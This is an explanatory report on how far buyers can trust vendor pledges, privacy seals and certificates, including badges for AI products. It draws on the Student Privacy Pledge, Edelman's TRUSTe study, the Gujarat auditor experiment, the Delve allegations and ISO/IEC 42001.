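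FPF also referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) removed PowerSchool, whose software holds records for school districts, from the Student Privacy Pledge in 2025 after hackers stole students' and teachers' personal information. According to *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, the company appeared not to have required a second proof of identity besides a password on the account the hackers used. FPF said only that this would "potentially" violate the security commitment. PowerSchool did not provide further information within FPF's standard 30-day review period.

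In both cases FPF acted without inspecting the company's systems, and the company's failure to answer helped decide the outcome. A new pledge could therefore require signatories to answer the organiser's questions within 30 days, since an outsider can easily prove that a company didn't answer but may struggle to prove that its security was unreasonable.

Both reviews also began with press coverage of a very large breach. A fifteen-person vendor that loses three schools' records may never make the news, so being on such a list would show little about its conduct.

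### What public enforcers did about Illuminate

On 6 November 2025, more than three years after the referral, California, New York and Connecticut announced settlements with Illuminate totaling $5.1 million. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) gives New York's share as $1.7 million for 1.7 million affected students, or $1 each. Illuminate also had to improve its security, including access controls and limits on how long it keeps data.

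The Pledge played a small part in this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that Illuminate had advertised its signature and that FPF had dropped the company. Those facts may have helped the false advertising claim. But the complaint relied mainly on state laws about student data, data security and medical records, which would have applied to Illuminate even if it had never signed. The case ended in a settlement, which left open whether breaking the Pledge would have been unlawful by itself.

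The referral probably wasn't decisive either. New York's education department had opened its investigation in April 2022, four months before FPF acted, and Connecticut joined the settlement even though FPF hadn't referred the case there.

The FTC announced its own case in December 2025. Its complaint relied on Illuminate's privacy policy and school district contracts, and did not mention the Pledge. The FTC tightened its order after public comments and made it final in June 2026. The order requires Illuminate to run a proper security programme and delete data it does not need, and bars it from misrepresenting how quickly it will report a breach. The FTC announced no fine for the original conduct, but each future violation of the order could cost Illuminate up to $51,744.

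By then more than four years had passed since the breach. Illuminate still existed and could be held responsible, partly because Renaissance Learning, a larger education company, had bought it in April 2022. AllHere, by contrast, filed for liquidation about five months after launching its Los Angeles chatbot.

### Why the Pledge ended and what remains of it

FPF retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025, explaining that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014. It said these laws covered many of the same principles, often went further, and applied to companies whether or not they had signed. Schools and vendors had also become more concerned with cybersecurity and AI. John Verdi, FPF's senior vice-president for policy, told Mollenkamp that the Pledge had not been designed for the problems AI was raising and that building an approach to AI from scratch made more sense.

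FPF considers former signatories still bound, but only for data they collected while they were signatories. If a vendor signed in 2019 and stayed on the list until the Pledge ended, its promise not to sell personal information would still protect a pupil's record from 2023, but protection for a record from September 2025 would depend on state law and the school's contract. To rely on the promise, a school would have to show that the vendor was a signatory when it collected the data. FPF asked companies to remove references to the Pledge and promised to keep its public list of signatories only until 31 July 2025, so the school may need its own dated copy of the list.

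While it lasted, the Pledge gave schools a shared starting point. FPF reported that many districts consulted it when they reviewed vendors, and that many schools required contracts modelled on it, which the schools could enforce themselves. *Pledge 2020*, a statement from the National School Boards Association (NSBA), backed the revised version. A small district with no privacy lawyer was better off having a list of companies whose policies somebody had read. FPF did not offer the Pledge as a substitute for a district's own checks, and when it retired the Pledge, it reminded schools that their duty to vet vendors had always gone beyond checking for a signature.

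State laws supplied much of what the Pledge lacked. They applied to vendors that would never have volunteered, and some set firmer standards, such as New York's encryption rule. Many also required a district to sign a data agreement with a vendor before sharing records.

Student data laws can go unenforced for years. Connecticut enacted its law in 2016 and brought its first case under it, against Illuminate, nine years later. The settlement with Illuminate was also the first enforcement of California's law on pupils' data, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Edtech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). These laws cover only education. An employer buying a hiring tool may have no comparable law to make a vendor's vague promise precise, and so has more reason to insist on precise wording.

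## Ask which firms sign: the evidence from privacy seals

A careless vendor can sign a precisely worded pledge as easily as a careful one, so a buyer also needs to know which kind of firm tends to sign. The privacy seals that spread across commercial websites from the late 1990s offer some of the best evidence, because researchers could run the same tests on sites with and without a seal. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had helped found. Members could display its logo on their sign-up and checkout pages. A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of local American organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

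### When a seal is good news

Suppose a shopper who knows nothing about a website sees a seal on it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the site is trustworthy:

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) / P(seal)

Here P(good) is the share of all sites that are trustworthy, and P(seal) is the share of all sites that hold the seal. P(seal | good) is the share of trustworthy sites that hold the seal, and P(good | seal) is the share of seal holders that are trustworthy.

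The seal is good news if P(good | seal) is greater than P(good), because the shopper then has more reason to trust the site than before. According to the formula, this happens only if P(seal | good) is greater than P(seal), which means that trustworthy sites hold the seal more often than sites in general. But sites in general are a mixture of trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, so P(seal) lies between the rates for the two groups. Trustworthy sites can therefore exceed the overall rate only if they exceed the rate for untrustworthy sites:

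P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad)

Edelman derived this condition and used it as a test. It does not depend on how many sites are honest overall. Even if nearly every site is honest, a seal is evidence that a site is dishonest when dishonest sites are more likely than honest ones to hold it.

### TRUSTe's members failed the test

Edelman took ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded how they behaved. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It installed each site's programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman then compared the ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million sites popular with customers of a large American internet provider.

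| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Because untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold the seal, a shopper who noticed it should have roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. Almost 95% of seal holders passed SiteAdvisor's tests, but some of the others were very bad. One of them, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and giving it one email address brought in 485 messages a week.

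Edelman adjusted for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, in case popular or commercial sites both buy more seals and fail more tests. TRUSTe's members still did worse. A site with downloads and sign-up forms also has more ways to fail than a page of plain text. When Edelman compared only sites with such features, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was about half as strong on the statistical model's scale, though still significant. So some of the raw gap probably reflects the kind of site that buys a seal.

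TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 members a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures cover all members, whereas the 5.4% figure covers only popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so he judged past members by their current behaviour, which makes the trend less certain than the comparison between sites with and without the seal.

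Edelman's explanation for the decline is that trustworthy companies founded the scheme, partly because they preferred private certification to FTC regulation. They gave the seal its good name, and less scrupulous firms could later share in it. Joining was fairly easy for those firms because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

### Stricter entry rules at BBBOnLine

BBBOnLine required more of applicants than TRUSTe did. They had to belong to a local BBB, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policies and practices. The two certifiers charged similar top annual fees, $7,000 for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe, so price probably doesn't explain why their members differed.

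The evidence that BBBOnLine's members were better than average is weak. If they had been no different from other sites, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions found no statistically significant difference either. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds among sites with downloads or forms, but the paper's estimate for those sites is unfavourable to BBBOnLine, though also not significant. The data do support the claim that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's clear problem with adverse selection.

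The strict rules also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, with a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new applications. The BBB also ran a Reliability seal with some 50,000 members, and it examined each of them less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members.

### TRUSTe's reply and other objections

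Edelman first posted the study in September 2006. TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog the same day that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal, and that every successful applicant had to change its website, policies or practices first. Both claims can be true without contradicting Edelman. If careful and careless applicants fail equally often, rejecting 12% of them does not improve the mix of members. The required changes may also have improved some members but still left them worse than the average site.

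TRUSTe also said it kept checking members after they joined, and that complaints had led to severe sanctions. Its example was Gratis Internet, which it had publicly expelled before New York's attorney general sued the company for selling users' details. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in an earlier investigation. TRUSTe's own reports listed 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had decided that none required a member to change anything.

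TRUSTe also disputed two of Edelman's examples, saying that Maxmoolah had left the programme and that FunWebProducts had never held a seal and was on the membership list by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and that the list also included six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts. Any errors in TRUSTe's list would also be in Edelman's data. But even if FunWebProducts and the six similar sites were all among the 50 untrustworthy members, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

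A harder objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking any TRUSTe rule. Edelman's main result therefore can't show that seal holders broke their privacy policies more often than other sites.

Edelman defends the SiteAdvisor comparison by arguing that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) cites a supporting study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier approved of a site's business practices. Edelman also cites research on privacy itself by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that seal holders' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection. Buyers can set the SiteAdvisor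 comparison aside if they only want to know whether a site follows TRUSTe's rules, but not if they take the logo as a sign of a decent company.

Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper disclosed, and SiteAdvisor stood to gain if people trusted seals less. ClickZ's *Ben Edelman vs. TRUSTe* quoted Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant whose firm had worked for TRUSTe, as saying that SiteAdvisor was not a research tool. The conflict of interest is a good reason to look for other evidence. But if the ratings of other sites were correct, more than half of the 50 bad ratings would have to be wrong for TRUSTe's members to match everyone else.

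*Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014), a later study that did not use SiteAdvisor's ratings, found a milder result for security seals, which show that a certifier has scanned a website for weaknesses. It matched 2,238 sites that had a seal with 2,238 sites of the same type and similar popularity that didn't, and checked each for nine signs of good or bad security practice. The sites with seals did better on one, worse on two and about the same on the rest, so a shopper couldn't have used the seals to pick out better or worse sites.

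### A better result among school apps

Some badges do mark better products. Internet Safety Labs (2023), an organisation that tests software, found that school apps with an outside certificate or a privacy promise, such as the Student Privacy Pledge, were safer overall than apps with neither. Lisa LeVasseur (2026) of Internet Safety Labs later told Vermont's legislature that 7.9% of apps with a certificate or promise showed advertisements, compared with 18.6% of the rest. For retargeting ads, which follow people around the internet based on what they have looked at, the shares were 2.0% and 12.1%.

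The results varied with what each certificate covered. Some certified that an app complied with the federal children's privacy law. Only 61 apps had one of these. None of them showed retargeting ads, but 21.6% showed ads of some kind, slightly more than among apps with no certificate or promise, a difference of one or two apps. The certificates were a good guide to behavioural advertising, which they ruled out, but not to advertising in general. LeVasseur told Education Week (2023) that such certifications "may not be doing what you think they are".

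According to THE Journal's *Majority of School Apps Advertising to Kids Even In SOPIPA States* (2023), apps whose vendors themselves claimed to comply with the children's privacy law did somewhat better than apps with no certificate or promise. Internet Safety Labs had expected such claims to be worthless. Perhaps a vendor that knows the law well enough to mention it is more likely to follow it. Classroom apps may also be more likely than general-purpose apps to come with such claims, and may carry fewer ads anyway. Either way, adverse selection can't be assumed for every pledge and has to be checked.

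### Why weak seals survive

If every shopper knew that a seal meant nothing, firms would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that weak seals last because some shoppers learn slowly and others never question them. A seal can be worth buying even if it persuades few people. In 2006 TRUSTe charged companies with revenues below $1 million at least $649 a year. A shop that makes $10 on each sale, whether it is honest or not, would recover that fee with 65 extra sales. If it has 20,000 visitors a year and three-quarters of them ignore seals, it needs to win over only about one in 77 of the rest.

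Experiments confirm that seals can increase sales. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* describes a randomised experiment covering 9,098 visits to one online shop, in which the seal made visitors more likely to buy. Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, analysed more than 250,000 transactions from similar experiments at 493 shops. Seals helped most at shops with low sales and among new shoppers, but displaying more than two made people less likely to complete a purchase. A shop with low sales is not necessarily unknown, but the result suggests that a seal is most persuasive when buyers know little else about the seller. Buyers know similarly little about a small AI vendor, whether or not it is careful.

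Large seal providers ran these experiments and supplied the data, and they profit when seals appear to work. Because they showed the seal at random, the increase in sales is hard to attribute to anything else, but a provider can still choose which experiments to share.

Buyers become more sceptical when they learn that a seal is weak. Lins and colleagues showed 757 Americans a website for an invented cloud storage service that displayed an invented seal. Everyone except a control group then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as either reliable or unreliable and its certifier as either credible or not. Readers told that both were good doubted the seal and the certifier less than any of the other three groups of readers did. Readers told that the certifier lacked credibility doubted the seal's reliability even when the article called the seal reliable.

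Participants who mistrusted the certifier also tended to mistrust the storage service displaying its seal, and some suspected the service of trying to manipulate them. A careful vendor that buys a discredited badge may therefore look worse than it would without one. But the article participants read accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how much they disbelieved the seal, and they were rating an imaginary service, not spending money. They were also shown the relevant facts, which few real shoppers see. An organisation buying an AI tool has more at stake than a shopper and more time to find out how a badge works.

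### Entry tests that careless AI vendors would struggle to pass

An AI badge is useful if its entry test rejects enough careless vendors to offset their greater eagerness to apply. Suppose 700 careful vendors and 300 careless ones sell hiring tools, and a badge requires only a form and a fee. If 20% of the careful vendors and 40% of the careless ones get it, the holders are 140 careful vendors and 120 careless ones, so careless vendors make up 46% of the holders but only 30% of the market. If the certifier then adds a test that 10% of careful applicants and 80% of careless ones fail, 126 careful vendors and 24 careless ones remain, and the careless share falls to 16%. If 12% of each group failed instead, the careless share would stay at 46%.

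Paperwork is unlikely to separate careful vendors from careless ones, because a careless vendor can get a chatbot to write its policies in minutes. A high entry fee can do harm, since a large careless company may pay it more easily than a careful start-up. A better approach is to test the same product that customers use, with cases the vendor hasn't seen. For a hiring tool, the certifier could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether the recommendations change. Passing would be harder for a careless vendor than for a careful one, as Spence's theory requires.

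The certifier can also check where the product sends data. Utah State Board of Education's *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing* describes how researchers examined the network traffic from apps used in the state's schools and found that some were collecting information that their privacy agreements didn't include and sharing it with third parties, including advertisers. For a school chatbot, a tester could enter the details of invented pupils and record which servers received them. If Whiteley's account of AllHere is right, a test that also covered traffic leaving AllHere's own servers could have revealed the problem before any real pupil used Ed.

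Old records are useful for the same reason. A vendor that tests for bias every three months can produce two years of dated results in an afternoon, but a careless vendor would have to forge them or wait two years. BBBOnLine's requirement for a good complaints record worked similarly. Such a requirement would be unfair to a careful vendor that started last year, so an AI scheme could offer new companies a provisional badge while it monitors them.

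Charging for each attempt also costs careless vendors more. Suppose a test costs $4,000, and a careful vendor passes 90% of the time and a careless one 20%. The careful vendor would need 1.1 attempts on average, costing about $4,400, and the careless one would need 5, costing $20,000. If the badge brings in $10,000 of extra profit, only the careful vendor has reason to keep trying. The certifier has to use new test cases each time, or a careless vendor will learn the answers. A careless vendor could also improve its product until it passes, which would benefit buyers.

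A buyer or the head of a pledge scheme can find out how demanding a test is by submitting a product that ought to fail. Van Goethem and colleagues built an online shop with twelve known security weaknesses and got eight seal providers to scan it. Two providers found nothing, and even the best found fewer than half of the weaknesses it could have caught. Someone could test an AI certifier the same way, by submitting a hiring tool built to favour men, and buyers can ignore the badge if the tool earns it.

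A demanding scheme may stay as small as BBBOnLine's, because testing takes time and many vendors won't apply. There is also a commercial argument for staying small. *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, summarises research that found a badge is worth more to sellers when few of them have it. But if only 30 vendors in a market of 1,000 hold a good badge, most careful vendors will be without one. So a buyer shouldn't reject a vendor just for lacking the badge, but can ask it to take the same test.

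## Ask who checks: certifiers paid by the firms they certify

A demanding test helps buyers only if the certifier carries it out, and the certifier may have little reason to. In most schemes the vendor picks the certifier and pays its fee. Suppose a badge costs $5,000 a year, a proper check takes $3,000 of staff time, and a glance at the vendor's paperwork takes $500. The certifier makes $2,000 a year from a careful vendor if it checks properly and $4,500 if it only glances at the paperwork. The gap is wider with a careless vendor. A proper check would end in a refusal, so the certifier would spend $3,000 and earn no fee, while a glance earns $4,500 now and probably again next year. A certifier that collects its fee before testing loses less by refusing, but it still gives up the renewals.

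A certifier also has a reputation to protect, but the vendors who pay it and the buyers who rely on it may want different things. A careless vendor will look for a lenient certifier, so a reputation for leniency can bring in business. The certifier loses business from it only when enough buyers notice and the badge stops helping vendors sell.

### TRUSTe's missed reviews

TRUSTe, whose members did so badly in Edelman's comparison, told visitors to its website that it recertified every company with its privacy seal each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not make its clients update their privacy policies, which still described it as a non-profit in wording TRUSTe had given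 them.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how and when it certified companies. It also had to keep detailed records for ten years of its work running an approved programme under the federal children's privacy law. The FTC made the order final in March 2015. Any later violation could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000.

Chris Babel, TRUSTe's chief executive, replied that those clients had signed multi-year agreements and that TRUSTe had recertified most of them every two years, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The company also said that the missed reviews were a small share of its total. Both points may be true, but TRUSTe had promised a review every year, and visitors who saw a seal could not tell whether that company's review had been missed. Multi-year agreements also weaken the incentive to do annual reviews, because once a client has committed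 to several years of fees, a review in the middle costs the certifier money and brings in nothing extra.

Several advocacy groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America, called the $200,000 "far too low to deter future violations". It was less than $200 for each missed review, well below even TRUSTe's minimum yearly fee, though that fee covered more than the review. The FTC answered that the sum reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the reviews it failed to conduct. But if TRUSTe had to give up only a portion, it still gained by skipping the reviews, leaving aside its legal costs and any clients it lost. In the inequality, S was smaller than c, so even certain discovery would not have been enough to deter TRUSTe without some loss of future business.

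The groups also wanted the FTC to publish TRUSTe's reports on its children's programme, but the FTC refused, noting that most of the missed reviews were unrelated to that programme. An AI scheme could do something much simpler and publish the date of each member's last check beside its name, so that anyone could see when a review was overdue.

### An experiment that changed who paid the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke.

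Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors didn't take all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

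The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random, assigned their auditors by lottery, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

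Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at both groups of plants. The table gives the approximate share of readings, across all pollutants, that fell within the legal limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% |
| The experiment | 67% | 62% |

Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut that to about 5%. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For particles in smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%.

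Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants and reported more honestly where the experiment had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from bringing in better auditors. A certifier's good reputation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm that is honest under one arrangement may not be under another. Still, in related work in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

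### From honest reports to less pollution

Six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured what the plants were releasing. Plants in the reformed system had lower pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest audit therefore seriously threatened only the worst polluters, and they were the ones that cleaned up. A certifier that reports accurately on AI vendors will likewise change little unless somebody acts on bad results, for example by withdrawing the badge or refusing to buy.

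The experiment has several limits even as a guide to pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time. A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the average fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking.

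Some of this carries over easily to software. A second tester can remeasure the bias of a hiring tool, just as they can remeasure the pollution in a factory's waste water. But the second tester needs the same version of the tool, and if the vendor rents its model, the supplier may have changed it since the first test. A certification scheme could require vendors to keep the tested version available for a month.

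The bigger difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, while an AI vendor that dislikes its assigned tester can switch to a badge that is easier to earn. Random assignment is therefore more likely to work if buyers insist on it, perhaps as a group of school districts or through an insurer that covers many clinics. Suppose 50 vendors each pay $4,000 into a common fund, and testers earn no more for passing a vendor than for failing it. If a test costs $3,000, the $200,000 fund can test every vendor once, retest ten of them without warning, and still have $20,000 for administration.

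### The allegations against Delve

Many young companies need proof of good security before a larger customer will buy from them. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by two former MIT students, sells software meant to help companies get that proof quickly. Much of its business concerns SOC 2, a voluntary American scheme in which an accounting firm examines a company's security measures and reports on them. By 2026 Delve was valued at $300 million, and its customers included the AI company Lovable.

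In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused Delve of fraud. The writer's post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, produced near-identical reports for hundreds of clients and relied on audit firms that approved them without real checks. It also described ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and a public page that listed a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. The post linked to what DeepDelver said were leaked reports.

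Delve denies this. Its founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said they mixed invented claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Delve also said that independent auditors make the final decision and that "we have never signed an audit report", as quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026).

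The statement about signatures doesn't answer the main accusation, which is that Delve wrote conclusions for other firms to sign. The point about templates is a better defence, but a limited one. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued guidance on SOC 2 work in which the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients. Such work breaches professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The guidance doesn't mention Delve, but it implies that a shared template can explain similar wording and can't excuse an auditor who ran the same tests on every client regardless of its risks. The dispute is partly about whether the auditors of Delve's clients did that.

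Other facts are better established. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and one of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". Lovable and other customers said they were moving to competitors. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, a start-up whose security incident led to a data breach at the web-hosting company Vercel. None of this proves the accusation, since customers may leave because of bad publicity alone and hackers also break into companies that were honestly audited.

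The case also points to a conflict of interest that exists whichever side is right. DeepDelver claims that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. An auditor that gets most of its work from one software platform risks losing far more than one fee if it fails the platform's clients. The AICPA has warned that some accounting firms rely too heavily on such platforms, and it now tells the people who review those firms to look more closely. Where the risk seems high, a reviewer may compare about five reports by different partners.

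DeepDelver also admits that their own employer adopted Delve's standard policies even though it knew the policies were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. If that is true, the customer was partly at fault, and neither it nor Delve had much reason to tell the people who relied on those policies. The price may also have been a warning. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour security test. As in Gujarat, a price that seems too low to pay for the work is a reason to ask whether anybody did it. Buyers have their own interest in asking, since, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out, liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it.

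### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate an AI vendor is most likely to name is ISO/IEC 42001, after an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. To conform, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, choose safeguards, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong.

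The standard sets no maximum error rate or fairness threshold. Acme, the hiring-tool vendor from the earlier example, might have a written procedure for comparing how often its tool recommends men and women. The auditor can check that Acme follows the procedure, keeps the results and responds when a result fails Acme's own criteria. But if those criteria are lenient, Acme can still hold the certificate while its tool favours men quite strongly. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure the pollution itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mainly checks that the vendor has a sound routine for measuring its tool's results.

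That is still worth something, because the routine leaves dated records that a buyer can ask to see.

The vendor decides which parts of its work the certificate will cover, and the certificate states this scope. If the scope is "development of the customer-support assistant", the certificate is no evidence about the hiring tool the vendor also sells. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists the safeguards the vendor has chosen and its reasons for omitting others. A vendor may also point to a certificate held by the company whose model it rents, but that certificate covers the supplier's management system, not what the vendor has built on top of the model.

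### The difference accreditation makes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write the standards but does not certify anyone. In most countries, anyone can start a business that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To accredit a certifier, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, examines the certifier's procedures and watches some of its auditors at work.

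An accredited certifier must follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It must visit each client at least once a year and carry out a full recertification every three years, so it could not leave two years between reviews as TRUSTe did. It may not sell clients advice on building the management system it will certify. An unaccredited certifier might follow the same rules, but nobody outside has confirmed that it does.

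ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Certifiers must ensure that their audit teams and the people who make the final decision understand AI and its risks. The standard also covers how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering very quick audits.

Neither standard stops the vendor from choosing and paying its certifier. A public regulator also certified Gujarat's auditors and could revoke their certificates, but they still misreported. They became more honest when somebody repeated their measurements and the plants no longer controlled their pay. Accreditation makes gross neglect by a certifier more likely to be exposed, so a buyer should prefer an accredited certificate, but a second test is still necessary.

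### The European rule on sustainability labels

The European Union has tackled a similar problem with green labels. Directive 2024/825 bans traders from displaying a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme that meets certain conditions. Member states must apply the ban through their national laws from 27 September 2026.

The scheme must publish its requirements, develop them in consultation with experts and other interested groups, and admit any trader that can meet them on fair terms. It must be able to suspend or withdraw the label when a trader breaks the rules. A body independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. TRUSTe would not have met the last condition, because it owned the scheme and did the checking itself.

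A similar law for AI would stop vendors from inventing their own badges, such as a shield reading "Certified Fair AI" on a home page. It would also give buyers a public set of rules to read before deciding how much to trust a badge.

An AI version of the directive would need to fill some gaps. The directive leaves the content of the rules largely to each scheme, so an independent body may faithfully check that traders meet a very low standard. It lets the trader pay for the check. It also protects consumers, whereas small AI vendors mostly sell to schools, clinics and employers. A regulator copying the directive would have to extend it to sales between organisations, and could borrow from Gujarat by requiring the scheme to assign the checker and repeat some of the checks.

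### Questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can send the vendor these questions in writing. Most need only a document or a short answer, which a vendor with a sound certificate should have ready.

1. **Which product and which activities does it cover?** Ask for the full certificate and any statement of applicability, because the logo on a website leaves out the scope.
2. **Did the certifier test the product or review the vendor's procedures?** If it tested the product, ask for the results and the version number. If it reviewed procedures, ask for the vendor's own latest test results.
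3. **Who accredited the certifier, and for this particular standard?** A certifier may have accreditation for information security but not for AI. Look it up in the accreditation body's own register instead of following a link from the vendor.
4. **Who chose the certifier, and who paid it?** If a software platform recommended the auditor, ask how much of the auditor's work comes from that platform.
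5. **How many days did the audit take, and what did it cost?** A few hours is not long enough to examine a company's security, whatever the report concludes.
6. **What did the auditor find wrong?** A report with no problems at all may mean an excellent vendor or an auditor who didn't look. A vendor that can describe a fault and how it fixed the fault is more convincing.
7. **When did the certifier last check, and when will it check again?** Confirm the date with the certifier, which should also be able to say how many certificates it refused or withdrew last year.
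8. **Does the report resemble the auditor's other reports?** A buyer comparing several vendors may already hold two by the same firm. Shared headings are normal, but identical risks and tests for a school chatbot and a payroll tool are not.
9. **Will the vendor let somebody repeat one of the checks?** The buyer should choose which one. It might ask to see the access log for a particular day, or run 50 invented job applications through the tool.

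## Ask what a breach would cost: the evidence from environmental pledges

Even an honest check gives a vendor little reason to keep its promise if failing the check has no consequences. The best evidence on the consequences of failure comes from environmental pledges, because governments make many factories report their pollution and many banks report their loans, whether or not they have signed a pledge. Researchers can use those records to see whether signing changed what firms did. They can also look at what happened to firms that missed their targets.

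### Who joined Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care because its members shared a bad reputation. In 1984, an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. From late 1989, the industry's trade association required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

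The codes set out practices for firms to follow but no results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

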